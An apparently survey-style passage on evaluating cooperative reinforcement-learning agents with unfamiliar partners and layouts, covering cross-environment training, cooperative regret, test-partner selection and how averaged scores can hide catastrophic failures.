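If a policy fails because its training layout never varied, the obvious remedy is to vary the layout, but it is an open question whether this also helps with new partners. In Jha and colleagues' version, called cross-environment cooperation, a policy trains in self-play, with no pool of other partners, and the layout changes from episode to episode.

They first tried it in a small grid game. Two agents start on opposite sides and must occupy different goal squares. The pair loses 1 point per step and gains 3 for each step on which the agents occupy separate goals. If they take three steps to get there and stay for the remaining 97, they earn

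$$97 \times (3-1) - 3 = 191$$

points out of a notional 200, or 0.955. A pair that never manages it loses 100 points.

Ordinary self-play agents settled on fixed choices, such as "red goes up, blue goes down", and failed with agents that had settled on the opposite choices. Fictitious co-play agents did better with new partners in the layout they had trained on, but failed when the squares moved. Agents trained with random starting and goal positions scored 0.931 with new partners in that layout, which had been left out of their own training. They also did well in 100 other new arrangements. In this game, training on varied layouts was enough for agents to learn to cooperate with partners they had never met.

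The approach also worked in Overcooked, though the test kitchens resembled the training kitchens. The generator builds each training kitchen from the walls of one of the five standard layouts, places the equipment at random where the cooks can reach it, and may rotate the result. Jha and colleagues excluded the exact standard layouts from training and used them for testing, along with 100 new kitchens from the generator. Cross-environment agents beat all the single-kitchen methods in the 100 new kitchens. On average, they also beat them in the five standard kitchens, even though only the single-kitchen agents had trained there.

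The advantage was less clear with human partners. When eighty people played in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, the cross-environment agents scored higher than fictitious co-play agents but lower than E3T agents, which had trained in those kitchens. People nevertheless preferred the cross-environment agents, which collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents may have lost points by getting out of the way and by adapting to people who were playing poorly. Further training in one standard kitchen raised cross-play scores there but lowered them in the 100 new kitchens.

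Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* that testers should change partners and layouts together because the layout affects how partners must coordinate. A narrow passage, for instance, makes the game's cooks time their movements around each other. In the benchmark, agents train in generated kitchens and then play in the five standard ones, which they have never seen, with partners of low, medium and high skill. Another 32 test kitchens include transformed copies of one simple kitchen. These copies call for the same strategy as the original, so a low score in one suggests that the agent depends on where things are.

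None of the tested methods generalised well to both new kitchens and new partners. The only one that partly succeeded combined a specialised network with a second learning program that designed the training kitchens.

The two groups disagree about why their results differ. Jha and colleagues point out that the benchmark's generators can produce kitchens where no soup can be made, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues found such kitchens even late in training. But they object that training on variations of the test kitchens gives agents indirect access to the test. Both criticisms are fair. Jha and colleagues' results are good evidence that agents can learn to handle moved equipment, but weaker evidence that they can handle an unfamiliar floor plan.

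### Changing the partner and the layout together

Zhang and colleagues asked whether varied layouts are enough when the partner is also new. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, adds varied partners in two stages. First, several agents train separately in self-play across many layouts. Then a new policy trains across many layouts with frozen copies of these agents, saved early, midway and late in their training. The new policy also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires some prediction of what the partner will do. Jha and colleagues had tried combining varied partners with varied layouts and got poor results from standard networks. The prediction task seems to be part of the solution, because cross-play scores dropped clearly when Zhang and colleagues removed it.

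In the foraging game, two agents must meet at the same goal. Every method did well with familiar partners and familiar goals. Self-play and fictitious co-play both failed when the goals were new. Cross-environment self-play handled new goals but lost performance with a new partner. When both the goals and the partner were new, it earned about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play, the only method that performed well in that condition.

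This qualifies the earlier result that varied layouts alone prepare agents for new partners. The results may differ because the games do. Two agents that need separate goals can often each take the nearer one without any agreement, but agents that need the same goal must agree on which, and separate training runs can settle on different rules. Zhang and colleagues found different habits in Overcooked too, even among agents that had trained in many kitchens. In one corner of the Coordination Ring layout, some agents carrying an onion preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

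With all four conditions, a tester can check whether the two changes do more damage together than their separate effects would suggest. Let $p$ and $m$ be the familiar partner and layout, and $p'$ and $m'$ the new ones. The interaction is

$$I = J(\pi,p',m') - J(\pi,p',m) - J(\pi,p,m') + J(\pi,p,m)$$

The interaction between partner and layout is the score with a new partner and a new layout, minus the score with only the partner new, minus the score with only the layout new, plus the score with both familiar. It is zero if the combined drop equals the sum of the two separate drops, and negative if the combined drop is larger.

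The following scores are invented:

| | Familiar layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar partner | 200 | 160 |
| New partner | 170 | 20 |

The new partner alone lowers the score from 200 points to 170, and the new layout alone lowers it to 160. A tester who saw only those results might expect about 130 points with both changes. The policy scores 20, so the interaction is 20 − 170 − 160 + 200 = −110. The policy could be coping with a new partner by using side routes it knows, and with a new kitchen because its familiar partner still hands over onions in the usual way. With both changes, it would have neither the known routes nor the usual handovers.

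The interaction can be misleading by itself, especially in games where scores can't fall below zero. Suppose a policy scores 200 points with a familiar partner and layout, 100 with only the partner new, 0 with only the layout new, and 0 with both new. The interaction is +100, even though the team has collapsed. A tester should therefore look first at the score with both new, then use the interaction to judge whether the separate tests could have predicted it. The interaction is also a noisier estimate than the four mean scores used to calculate it. If each mean has an independent standard error of 10 points, the interaction has a standard error of 20.

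Zhang and colleagues don't calculate an interaction between new goals and new partners for the foraging game. Cross-environment self-play did poorly when both were new, but this may be mostly an effect of the partner, since the same method handled new goals well with a familiar partner.

All five methods that train in a single kitchen failed in cross-play on 100 extra held-out Overcooked kitchens. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored higher than cross-environment self-play. The kitchens came from the same generator design that Jha and colleagues used, so the objection about familiar walls applies here too.

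Zhang and colleagues also recruited 73 people, who each played one game with each of six kinds of agent, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Cross-Environment Co-Play earned significantly more than the other five, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had not trained in either kitchen, while four of the others had. But E3T, which had earned the most with people in the earlier study, was not among the six. Nobody played in the 100 extra kitchens, so it is unknown how well the method would do with people there.

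### Policies that should adapt as they play

A policy that could learn during play might need less varied training. In-context learners are meant to do this. They are sequence models, the kind of network behind chatbots, and they choose each action based on a record of recent play. Their weights stay fixed, so any improvement must come from the growing record. Jing and colleagues tested two such methods. Algorithm distillation trains a model to imitate the histories of other agents as they improve from random to expert play. The decision-pretrained transformer learns to predict an expert's next action.

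Both trained in games with 80 partners that had learned by reinforcement learning. The test partners were hand-written programs from four families, ranging from cooks that contributed little on their own to ones that could do almost the whole job. For comparison, the researchers replaced the tested policy with one that acted at random. As before in OvercookedV2, the team lost 20 points for each wrong dish.

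| Condition, always with new partners | Algorithm distillation | Decision-pretrained transformer | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six familiar kitchens, mean | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Worst of these six kitchens | −7.9 | −15.9 | 0.0 |
| New kitchen with a recipe sign on one side only | 4.4 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| New kitchen, turned upside down | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

The two methods were hardly better than random actions even in familiar kitchens, and many of their good scores came from the partner. With the most capable family of partners, for example, both averaged 40 points in four of the six kitchens, where the random policy averaged between 35 and 40. In the worst familiar kitchen, with the least capable partners, algorithm distillation averaged −18.0 and the transformer −23.4, while the random policy scored zero. The transformer's score is equivalent to slightly more than one wrong dish per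 episode.

In the upside-down kitchen, a highly capable partner scored lower with a trained policy than with a random cook. The average was 17.9 points with the random cook, 3.3 with algorithm distillation and 2.3 with the transformer. Jing and colleagues conclude that the methods rely on memorised features of the layout. The scores are consistent with that, but the policies did so poorly with new partners in familiar kitchens that the new layout can't be the only cause. The benchmark's main results also can't be used to test whether the effects of a new layout and a new partner interact, because they include no familiar partners and so cover only two of the four combinations of layout and partner.

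The largest losses came in a familiar kitchen; no average in the new kitchens was below −2.2. The kitchens differ, so the comparison is not direct, but it suggests that a greater change need not produce a more negative return, since a policy may just stall in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Scores did not improve noticeably over successive episodes, so the policies were not learning about their partners during play. Larger networks, longer records of play and information about the partner's actions helped only a little or inconsistently. A different training method that aimed directly at higher returns did no better overall.

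Coding agents can avoid part of this problem by writing a new policy for each kitchen. Chirra and colleagues gave the agents a written description of the game and let them test and revise their programs. Independently written programs also worked well together in newly designed OvercookedV2 kitchens. The language models could in principle have memorized solutions to the older benchmark kitchens, but when the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to name the six layouts, it got none right. These results are good evidence that the method can handle a new kitchen if it has time to prepare, but not that a finished program would still work if someone moved the pot.

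## Choosing the partners, layouts and reference scores for a test

A tester can run only a small share of the possible partners and layouts, so the choice of conditions strongly affects what a test can find. It is best to proceed in this order:

1. State where the policy will run and who its partners will be.
2. List the ways in which those partners and layouts may vary.
3. Build or collect partners from several sources, and layouts that cover the list.
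4. Cross the partners with the layouts.
5. Remove duplicates, and set aside conditions in which no policy could succeed.
6. Fix the weights, reference scores and failure thresholds, and only then run the tested policy.

### From the intended use to a list of conditions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing cooperation with new partners, that the training algorithm determines which partners a policy trains with, but the partners it will meet in use depend on its intended purpose. A care robot and a football-playing agent therefore need different test partners, even if the same algorithm trained them.

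The intended use should also determine how much each condition counts. *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for training and testing cooperative agents, describes equal weights for all test partners as common practice. But the choice of weights can change which policy scores higher. Çetinkaya and colleagues gave fires in Palisades and the Pyrenees equal weight because a coordinator might have to work in either place. With those weights, the Pyrenees-trained coordinator scores 0.480 and the Palisades-trained one 0.429. If nine fires in ten were like those in Palisades, the Palisades-trained coordinator would score higher, by about 0.864 to 0.850. The order switches when Palisades fires make up about 82% of the total, so a tester who sets the weights after seeing the scores can choose which coordinator ranks first.

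Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, listed variations to test by considering unusual partners and unusual situations separately. Their partners for Overcooked included an expert, a beginner, a cook who insists on delivering the soup and one who has stopped playing. The situations included counters full of objects and a cook holding something useless. They then watched trained agents and played with them to find more cases. They built several versions of each case with slightly different starting positions, because a learned policy's behaviour can change with details that shouldn't matter.

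Some of these variations can serve as training goals for test partners. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reward a partner for the team's score and add a bonus or penalty for chosen events. They train a second policy alongside it to be its best response. This produces partners that have different habits but still try to complete the task. However, someone has to choose the events, so any habit that nobody thought of will be missing.

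### ROTATE's test partners

Wang, Rahman and colleagues tested ROTATE on six tasks and assembled between 9 and 13 partners for each. Five are the standard kitchens. The sixth is a foraging game on a small grid, where two players must stand by an apple and pick it up together.

The partners come from self-play, BRDiv and hand-written policies. Self-play partners trained on the ordinary reward with different random seeds, and in Counter Circuit some earned extra reward for passing onions across the counter. BRDiv trains several pairs at once, rewarding each pair for playing well together and penalising it for playing well with members of other pairs. Hand-written cooks fill pots, deliver soup or do both. Some have a set probability of putting down whatever they hold on a nearby counter, which lets them pass things across in Forced Coordination. Hand-written foragers collect the apples in a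 fixed order.

| Task | Self-play | BRDiv | Hand-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Cramped Room | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Counter Circuit | 6 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Coordination Ring | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Forced Coordination | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |

The mix is uneven because Wang, Rahman and colleagues removed candidates that added no diversity. They trained a best response to each candidate, then paired every candidate with every best response. Suppose two cooks each score 200 points with their own best response and 190 with the other's. A policy that works well with one can probably work well with the other, so the second cook adds little to the test. If each scores only 30 points with the other's best response, they require different skills and the tester should keep both.

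But removing duplicates changes how much each source of partners contributes to the average. If every remaining partner counts equally, self-play partners make up 55% of the average in Counter Circuit but 15% in foraging. A tester who wants each source to count equally has to weight partners from smaller sources more heavily. And if most real partners behave alike, the test partner that represents them should count for more than one that represents a rare habit.

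Comparing scores can also make two partners look more different than they are. *JaxAHT* notes that partners that behave almost identically may seem to need separate best responses only because each best response is brittle. To guard against this, the study also trained a classifier to identify each pair from a record of its play. In Coordination Ring, records from different pairs fell into largely separate groups.

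Wang, Zhang and colleagues choose among candidates in another way. They describe each partner's best response by a list $\theta_i$ that counts how often certain events happen, such as picking up an onion. They then calculate a similarity for every two best responses,

$$K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j,$$

and look for the set of partners whose matrix $K$ has the largest determinant. If one best response places 10 onions and serves no soup, while another places none and serves 10, the lists are (10, 0) and (0, 10) and the determinant is 10,000. If the second list were (9, 1), the determinant would be only 100, because the two best responses would do nearly the same thing. The study compares best responses instead of the partners themselves because partners that look different may call for the same response. It also adds an earlier version of each selected partner, saved when the partner earned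 about half its final return, so that the set includes less skilled ones.

### Removing duplicate and uninformative layouts

Layouts need similar checks. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, You, Ha and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 small kitchens for training. Their program compared the arrangements to reject duplicates and used a path-finding algorithm to check that the cooks could reach the equipment. This kind of comparison may miss a mirrored kitchen, because most of its squares differ from the original. Mirrored kitchens are useful for finding policies that depend on fixed positions, but they shouldn't count as independent evidence in an average.

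Some layouts barely separate good methods from poor ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that even self-play agents did well with new partners in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, so *JaxAHT* left both layouts out of its comparison of methods. Leaving them out makes sense for ranking methods, but it would be risky in a search for catastrophic failures, because Gessler and colleagues found collapses in Forced Coordination.

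A condition can also be too easy to be informative. In mild weather in Palisades, every policy in the firefighting study averaged 0.995 or 0.996, including the one that chose tactics at random. Such a condition can confirm that a policy does no harm, but not that it has learned anything. Including it in the average raises every policy's score.

### Partners that resemble the training partners

A test partner that was absent from training can still behave much like the training partners. Wang, Rahman and colleagues trained their test partners with different random seeds from those of the tested methods, but fictitious co-play still did especially well with the self-play partners, probably because it trains with partners of the same kind. CoMeDi, which trains a series of partners to differ from one another, matched ROTATE in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination mostly because it scored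 highly with the self-play partners. In *JaxAHT*, the COLE method also did best with self-play partners. But resemblance doesn't guarantee a high average, since BRDiv supplied some of ROTATE's test partners and still did comparatively badly as a training method.

The choice of partners can change which method looks best. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked five methods in Counter Circuit with several kinds of partner. A method that trains with partners of varied hidden preferences came first with people but fourth with trained self-play partners, while COLE did the reverse. The ranking with people had a correlation of 0.10 with the ranking from self-play partners, 0.60 with the ranking from imitation models of human play, and 1.00 with the ranking from partners the team had generated, where 1 means identical order.

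In Coordination Ring the differences were smaller, with correlations of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.90. Ranking five methods is also a coarse measure, since swapping two adjacent methods lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90. The results are good evidence that testing with self-play partners can be misleading, but weaker evidence that any particular set of partners can replace people in a test.

Test partners from other sources can also inflate a method's score when they resemble the partners it trained with. Knott and colleagues trained one agent with a mixture of imitation models and planning programs designed to act like people. It scored higher on average than an agent trained only with imitation models, but the test partners were the same kind of mixture. The two agents did about equally well on hand-designed tests of unusual cases. Jing and colleagues found a similar effect in familiar kitchens,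 where their in-context learners did moderately better with held-out partners of the kind they had trained with than with hand-written ones.

At least one source of test partners should be unlike anything the policy trained with. *ConventionPlay* (2026) tests with hand-coded partners built independently of any training partners. In a repeated matching game, for example, one partner can perform only a few actions and copies the other player's last action only if it is one of them. Results should appear separately for each source, because an average would hide the fact that a policy does well only with partners like those it trained with.

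The same problem can arise when developers tune a method. *JaxAHT* tried up to 140 settings for each method and chose among them using partners that appeared in neither training nor the final test. But these partners came from some of the same training methods as the test partners, so the chosen settings may still have favoured the habits of partners trained in those ways.

### Cooperative regret and best-response normalisation

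A low score with a given partner and layout may mean that the tested policy played badly, or that no policy could have done better. To tell which, a tester needs a reference score for each combination of partner and layout. The natural choice is the return of the best response, the policy that earns the most with that partner in that layout.

Cooperative regret is the difference between that return and the tested policy's return:

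$$\mathrm{CR}(\pi, p, m) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', p, m) - J(\pi, p, m)$$

Best-response normalisation divides one by the other:

$$N(\pi, p, m) = \frac{J(\pi, p, m)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', p, m)}$$

A policy as good as the best response has a regret of 0 and a normalised score of 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues proposed the normalised score and called it best-response proximity. They combine results from many partners using the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores.

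A raw score can mislead because the reference score depends on the partner. ROTATE's reference scores for Counter Circuit range from 90.0 points with a cook that only plates and delivers soup to 213.1 with the best of the self-play cooks. A policy that scores 90 with the plating cook matches the reference, so its regret is zero. If it scores 90 with that self-play cook, its regret is 123.1 and its normalised score is 0.42.

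The failure threshold is still needed alongside both measures. If a user needs at least 100 points, the pairing with the plating cook still fails, because no known policy reaches that score with that cook. Retraining the policy would not help, so the user would have to change the partner or the kitchen. With the self-play cook, a better policy could avoid the failure.

A policy can have high regret even when no other policy would do better across the whole test. The best response can be different for every partner, and the policy often has to act before it knows which partner it has. Wang, Rahman and colleagues give the example of two agents who each pick one of two objects, once, and succeed only if they pick different ones. One partner always picks the first object and another always picks the second. Suppose success earns 1 point and the tested policy picks the first object with probability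 $q$. Its regret is $q$ with the partner who picks the first object and $1-q$ with the one who picks the second. These add up to 1 whatever the policy does, so the larger regret is never below 0.5. In a longer game, the policy could learn from its first mistake.

The ratio is also misleading when returns are negative. If the best response scores −60 points and the tested policy −120, the normalised score is 2, which looks like an improvement on the best response. The regret is 60 points, the actual shortfall. If the best response scores exactly zero, the ratio is undefined. Regret is therefore the better measure for games with penalties, such as OvercookedV2.

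### When the best response is only an estimate

In most games, nobody can calculate the true best response. The usual substitute is a policy trained with one partner until it seems to stop improving, but that policy may still fall well short of the best possible play. In *JaxAHT*, some of the tested agents scored higher than the policies meant to serve as best responses. The study attributes this to their training with many partners, which may have taught them skills that are hard to learn from one difficult partner. The tested agents also trained for longer, with at least 30 million steps compared with 10 million for each reference policy.

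A reference score that is too low makes the tested policy look better than it is. Suppose the true best response would score 200 points, the policy trained to approximate it scores 120, and the tested policy scores 110. The estimated regret is then 10 points instead of 90, and the normalised score is about 0.92 instead of 0.55. A tester could easily conclude that the condition was hard, when neither policy had learned to play it well.

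Both *JaxAHT* and Wang, Rahman and colleagues raise a partner's reference score whenever any other policy beats it. This brings the reference closer to the true maximum, though it may still be too low. The reference then depends on which policies were tested. If a new policy raises it, all earlier policies have higher regret with that partner, so their results need recalculating. The highest of many noisy averages also tends to be too high, which the tester can correct by running the winning pair again on new episodes.

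Before the test, evaluators can fix the rule for revising reference scores, even though the scores themselves may change. The absolute failure threshold should stay the same throughout. An exact reference is preferable where one exists. In the foraging game, for example, the perfect partner for a hand-written forager is easy to program, and the pair collects all the food.

### The firefighting ignition test

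In one test by Çetinkaya and colleagues, the reference score considerably changes the interpretation of the result. They trained a coordinator on Pyrenees fires that always started at the centre of the usual ignition area. It averaged 0.927 on fires from that point, but −0.069 when fires could start anywhere in the area.

It would be natural to blame the whole fall on overfitting, which means learning tactics that suit only the training cases. But the best policy tested on the varied fires, a coordinator trained on both Palisades and the Pyrenees, averaged only 0.018. The fall therefore has two parts:

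$$0.927 - (-0.069) = \underbrace{(0.927 - 0.018)}_{0.909,\ \text{harder fires}} + \underbrace{(0.018 + 0.069)}_{0.087,\ \text{regret}}$$

About 91% of the fall would have remained even with the best available policy. The fleet was too small for most Pyrenees fires, but the central fire was evidently easier than average, because two coordinators trained on varied fires also did well on it.

The regret of 0.087 is still important because it could mean six or seven more uncontained fires in every hundred. Among the other policies in the Pyrenees, those with higher mean scores also contained a larger share of fires. If the fixed-ignition coordinator followed the same pattern, it contained about 9% of the varied fires, while the coordinator trained on varied Pyrenees fires contained 15.5%.

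The reference here is the best policy that Çetinkaya and colleagues tested, not a true best response. A better coordinator might contain more fires with the same fleet, so the regret of 0.087 is better read as a minimum. If someone found a policy that averaged 0.2, the regret would rise to 0.269 and the part due to harder fires would shrink to 0.727.

### Competent partners and sabotage

A partner can make success impossible. Knott and colleagues point out that a cook who stands at the serving counter and never moves can prevent every delivery. Every policy then scores zero, including the best response, so the regret is also zero. Testing with this partner can't separate good policies from bad ones, but it lowers every policy's average score.

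Wang, Rahman and colleagues therefore require competent partners. A partner is competent if the best response to it earns an average return of at least $K$, chosen by the tester, when the pair starts from the normal positions. Whether a partner qualifies can depend on the layout. For example, an idle cook may be competent in Asymmetric Advantages, but never in Forced Coordination.

This rule depends only on what is possible from the start of an episode. Wang, Rahman and colleagues describe a robot chef in a kitchen with a narrow corridor. The robot cooks well, but if anyone comes too close, it stops for safety and stands still for the rest of the episode. The best-response partner keeps its distance and never triggers the stop, so the robot counts as competent. Once the robot has stopped, however, it blocks the kitchen and no partner can finish a dish.

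Suppose the best response earns 200 points with this robot, while the tested policy immediately comes too close and earns nothing. The policy's regret is 200 points when measured from the start, but zero when measured from just after the stop, because no policy could earn anything from there. The whole loss therefore came from approaching the robot, not from anything the policy did afterwards.

Wang, Rahman and colleagues define sabotage as a property of the objective used to train a partner, not of the partner's behaviour. An objective encourages sabotage if a partner can score higher on it by becoming incompetent in the situations it reaches with the tested policy. For example, a robot that stops may have learned to do so as a side effect of an objective that prioritises safety, or because its objective rewarded high regret in the tested policy and stopping was an easy way to produce it.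 Only the second objective encourages sabotage, although the robot behaves the same way in both cases.

Partners generated automatically for a test can learn to sabotage the team. Wang, Rahman and colleagues showed this in a five-step game where players choose between two cooperative actions and a third that loses the team a point and ends the game. In over a third of situations, partners trained only to maximise regret measured from the start of the game chose the harmful action almost every time. Partners almost never chose it when the training objective also required them to play competently from the situations reached during play, as ROTATE's does.

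For their test set, the same researchers adjusted BRDiv to avoid partners that did well with their own best response but scored close to zero with everyone else. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it could also remove partners with a genuine but incompatible convention, which are among those a tester most needs. A more direct check is to start from situations the tested policy reaches and see whether another policy can still succeed with the partner. If it can, the low score comes from mismatched conventions and the partner belongs in the test.

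That check shouldn't automatically exclude the safety-stop robot either. If the policy will work beside machines that stop when people or other robots come too close, keeping a safe distance is part of its task. Such a robot may be a poor training partner, because an agent that keeps triggering the stop learns little else, but it is a realistic test partner.

### Testing with incompetent partners

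Requiring partners to be competent excludes many real ones. People get distracted, beginners make mistakes and machines break down. A policy that works only with capable partners may be unsafe in a busy kitchen, even if its regret is low in every condition of the main test.

Knott and colleagues built tests for some of these cases. The partner stands still in some tests, acts at random in others, and in others blocks the place where the tested agent would normally fetch an ingredient. They checked whether the agent did something specific, such as taking over the partner's job or fetching the ingredient from a counter, rather than measuring only the return. They ran each test 50 times and recorded how often the agent succeeded.

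None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the tests overall. The tests were feasible, since a hand-written planning agent passed 75% of those with a motionless or random partner and 95% of those with other difficult partners. Its score serves as a reference, much as a best response's does.

Results with incompetent partners are most useful when reported separately. Averaging them with the other results would lower every policy's score by an amount that depends mainly on how many such partners the tester included. Reporting them separately also lets the tester use different criteria. For instance, a good score may be impossible with a partner who keeps serving the wrong dish, but some policies may limit the losses by keeping the wrong ingredients out of reach.

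Expert partners can be harder to work with than weaker ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues split their test partners by skill and found that current methods came closer to the best response with moderately skilled partners than with experts. They suggest training had not included enough varieties of expert play. A test with only beginners and broken machines as partners would miss this weakness.

### Return or regret as a guide to hard layouts

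A tester with thousands of possible layouts needs some way to decide which ones deserve a closer look. The simplest rule is to choose the layouts with the lowest returns. Another is to choose those with the highest regret. An invented example shows how they differ:

| Kitchen | Tested policy | Best response | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 200 | 160 |

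Ranking the kitchens by lowest return puts kitchen A first, although no policy could earn anything there. Kitchen C comes first when they are ranked by highest regret, because the tested policy misses the most points there.

You, Ha and colleagues compared the two rules as ways to choose training layouts. Their method gave priority to the kitchens and partners with which the agent had earned the lowest returns, while the versions they compared it with used regret. Agents trained with their method scored higher in all five new kitchens when tested with a simulated human partner. In a separate test with 20 people, their method beat the other training methods in every kitchen except the hardest.

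You et al. conclude that return suits cooperative games better than regret does, but they approximated regret with a measure called positive value loss. During training, an agent keeps predicting how much reward it will earn, and positive value loss measures how often and by how much the results beat those predictions. The calculation doesn't use a best response, so an agent that always fails in a kitchen and expects to fail has a positive value loss close to zero, even if a better policy could earn 200 points there.

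That may explain why the regret-based version gradually collected more easy kitchens, while the return-based one collected more very hard ones. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) had already called positive value loss a highly biased estimate of regret, because it depends on the agent's current policy. In *No Regrets* (2024), Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues examined two common approximations of regret in robot navigation and found that both tracked how often the agent succeeded instead of how much better it could do. True regret worked well where they could calculate it. The 2025 result is therefore evidence that low return is a better guide than positive value loss, but it leaves open whether it is better than regret itself.

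Selecting pairs of kitchen and partner for low return can produce pairs that are too hard for the agent to learn from, as You et al. acknowledge. Rutherford et al. add that programs which generate layouts to minimise return often produce unsolvable ones, and used only solvable layouts in their own tests.

This is less of a problem for a tester than for a trainer, because a low return may be a real loss to the user even if no policy could have avoided it. Return is also much easier to measure than regret, which requires training a best response for every partner and layout. A practical compromise is to remove layouts that are clearly impossible, rank the rest by return, and train best responses only for the worst. If a best response does much better than the tested policy, the failure was avoidable. If the best response does equally badly, the tester should try at least one other strong policy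 before deciding that the layout itself is too hard.

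## How averages hide a collapse

Testing a policy with four partners in five layouts produces 20 scores, which testers usually combine into one number. That number can be good even if the policy fails badly in some conditions, because high scores in others offset the low ones.

Let $p$ now stand for the share of episodes that fail, $S$ for the average return of the successful episodes and $F$ for the average return of the failed ones. The mean is then

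$$\text{mean} = (1-p)S + pF = S - p(S-F)$$

The second form shows that failures lower the mean by how often they happen, multiplied by how much worse they are than a success. The mean alone can't separate the two. If successful episodes average 100 points, all three of these policies average 70:

| Share of episodes that fail | Average return of a failure | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 70 |
| 10% | −200 | 70 |
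| 2% | −1,400 | 70 |

The first policy fails often, but a failure only wastes an episode. The third fails once in 50 episodes, and each failure cancels the score from 14 successful episodes.

A mean score can be far from any actual outcome, as the wildfire results show. Çetinkaya and colleagues found that missions scored either close to 1 or below zero. The coordinator trained in the Pyrenees contained 15.5% of the fires there and had a mean score of 0.017. If the contained fires scored about 1, the others must have averaged about −0.16, so the mean was not a typical result. The mean still ranks the policies sensibly within this scenario, because escaped fires lower the score by about the same amount under each policy. It is less informative when some failures are much worse than others.

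### Two failures in 20 conditions

In an invented test, policy A returns 100 points in 18 conditions and −200 in two. The two failures involve different partners and different layouts:

| | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Layout 3 | Layout 4 | Layout 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Partner 2 | 100 | −200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Partner 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
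| Partner 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | −200 | 100 | 40 |
| Average | 100 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 70 |

Policy B returns 60 points in all 20 conditions. Four common summaries all put A first:

| Summary | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70 | 60 |
| Median | 100 | 60 |
| Interquartile mean | 100 | 60 |
| Mean after raising negative scores to zero | 90 | 60 |

With 20 scores, the interquartile mean leaves out the lowest five, which include both of A's failures. B would rank first by minimum score and by conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst outcomes.

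Separate averages for each partner and layout don't expose the failures either, since all of them are positive. If both failures had involved the same partner, that partner's average would have been −20, and the tester would probably have noticed. A's averages of 40 and 25 are lower than B's 60, so a careful tester might look further. But an average of 40 could also mean that A does moderately well with that partner on every layout.

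Of the four summaries, only the plain mean depends on how bad the failures are. If A scored −300 instead of −200 in the two conditions where it fails, its mean would drop to 60, the same as B's, but the other three summaries would not change.

### Pooling different scenarios

Pooling treats results from different conditions as one sample. In the firefighting study, the Palisades-trained coordinator beats the fixed rule by 0.429 to 0.382 when the two main scenarios are pooled. It scores lower than the fixed rule in the Pyrenees (−0.113 compared with −0.088), but pooling hides this because the coordinator's lead of 0.119 in Palisades is nearly five times as large as that deficit.

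As with the reverse transfer, Çetinkaya and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the deficit is statistically significant. One passage gives a p-value above 0.05, but the paired test gives 0.0072.

The pooled figure is correct. Of the 2,000 test fires, 957 escaped under the coordinator and 1,051 under the fixed rule. Someone equally likely to face either scenario would see fewer fires escape with the coordinator, but someone working only in the Pyrenees would see 13 more escape in every thousand. Çetinkaya and colleagues print the separate results next to the pooled ones, so readers can see this difference.

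Pooled rankings also depend on which scenarios are in the pool. The coordinator scored well below the fixed rule on Salamis, so the rule leads by 0.451 to 0.413 when all three scenarios are weighted equally. The pooled test of the first two scenarios favoured the coordinator, with a p-value far below 0.001. That is strong evidence that its lead on that mixture of fires was not due to chance, but the test couldn't show that the lead would hold once a third scenario was added.

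### Weighting by convenience

When testers average over all episodes, conditions with more episodes count for more, and testers often run more episodes in the conditions that are easy to run. Suppose the two conditions in which policy A fails are slow to simulate, so the tester runs 20 episodes in each and 100 in each of the other 18. The same policy then averages 93 points over all 1,840 episodes instead of 70.

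Dividing runs between conditions in a convenient way can also give the hard conditions more weight in the average. To train one coordinator on both wildfire scenarios, Çetinkaya and colleagues gave each scenario the same number of decision steps. Because the episodes differed in length, only 44% of them took place in Palisades. They avoided this imbalance in the test by running 1,000 fires per scenario. If they had split the test fires in the same way as the training episodes, the Palisades-trained coordinator's pooled mean would have been 0.364 instead of 0.429.

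The remedy is to average within each condition first, then combine the results with weights fixed in advance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents on modified Atari games and averages each game's scores across its variants before combining the games, so games with many variants don't dominate the total. But a game's average can still hide a collapse in one variant, just as partner 2's average of 40 hides a score of −200.

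### Clipping negative scores

Some testers clip negative scores to zero, perhaps because they equate a negative score with no useful work. Clipping raises policy A's mean from 70 to 90. It would also make a condition with −2,000 points count the same as one with −200, or as one in which the team did nothing.

Standard Overcooked has the same effect because its scores cannot fall below zero. To tell a stalled team from one that keeps serving the wrong dish, a tester has to count wrong deliveries separately or use a game that penalises them.

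### Trimming, and what the interquartile mean was for

The interquartile mean is popular in large part because Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They wanted to compare training algorithms across many tasks when researchers can do only three to ten training runs per task. With so few runs, one algorithm can look better than another by luck.

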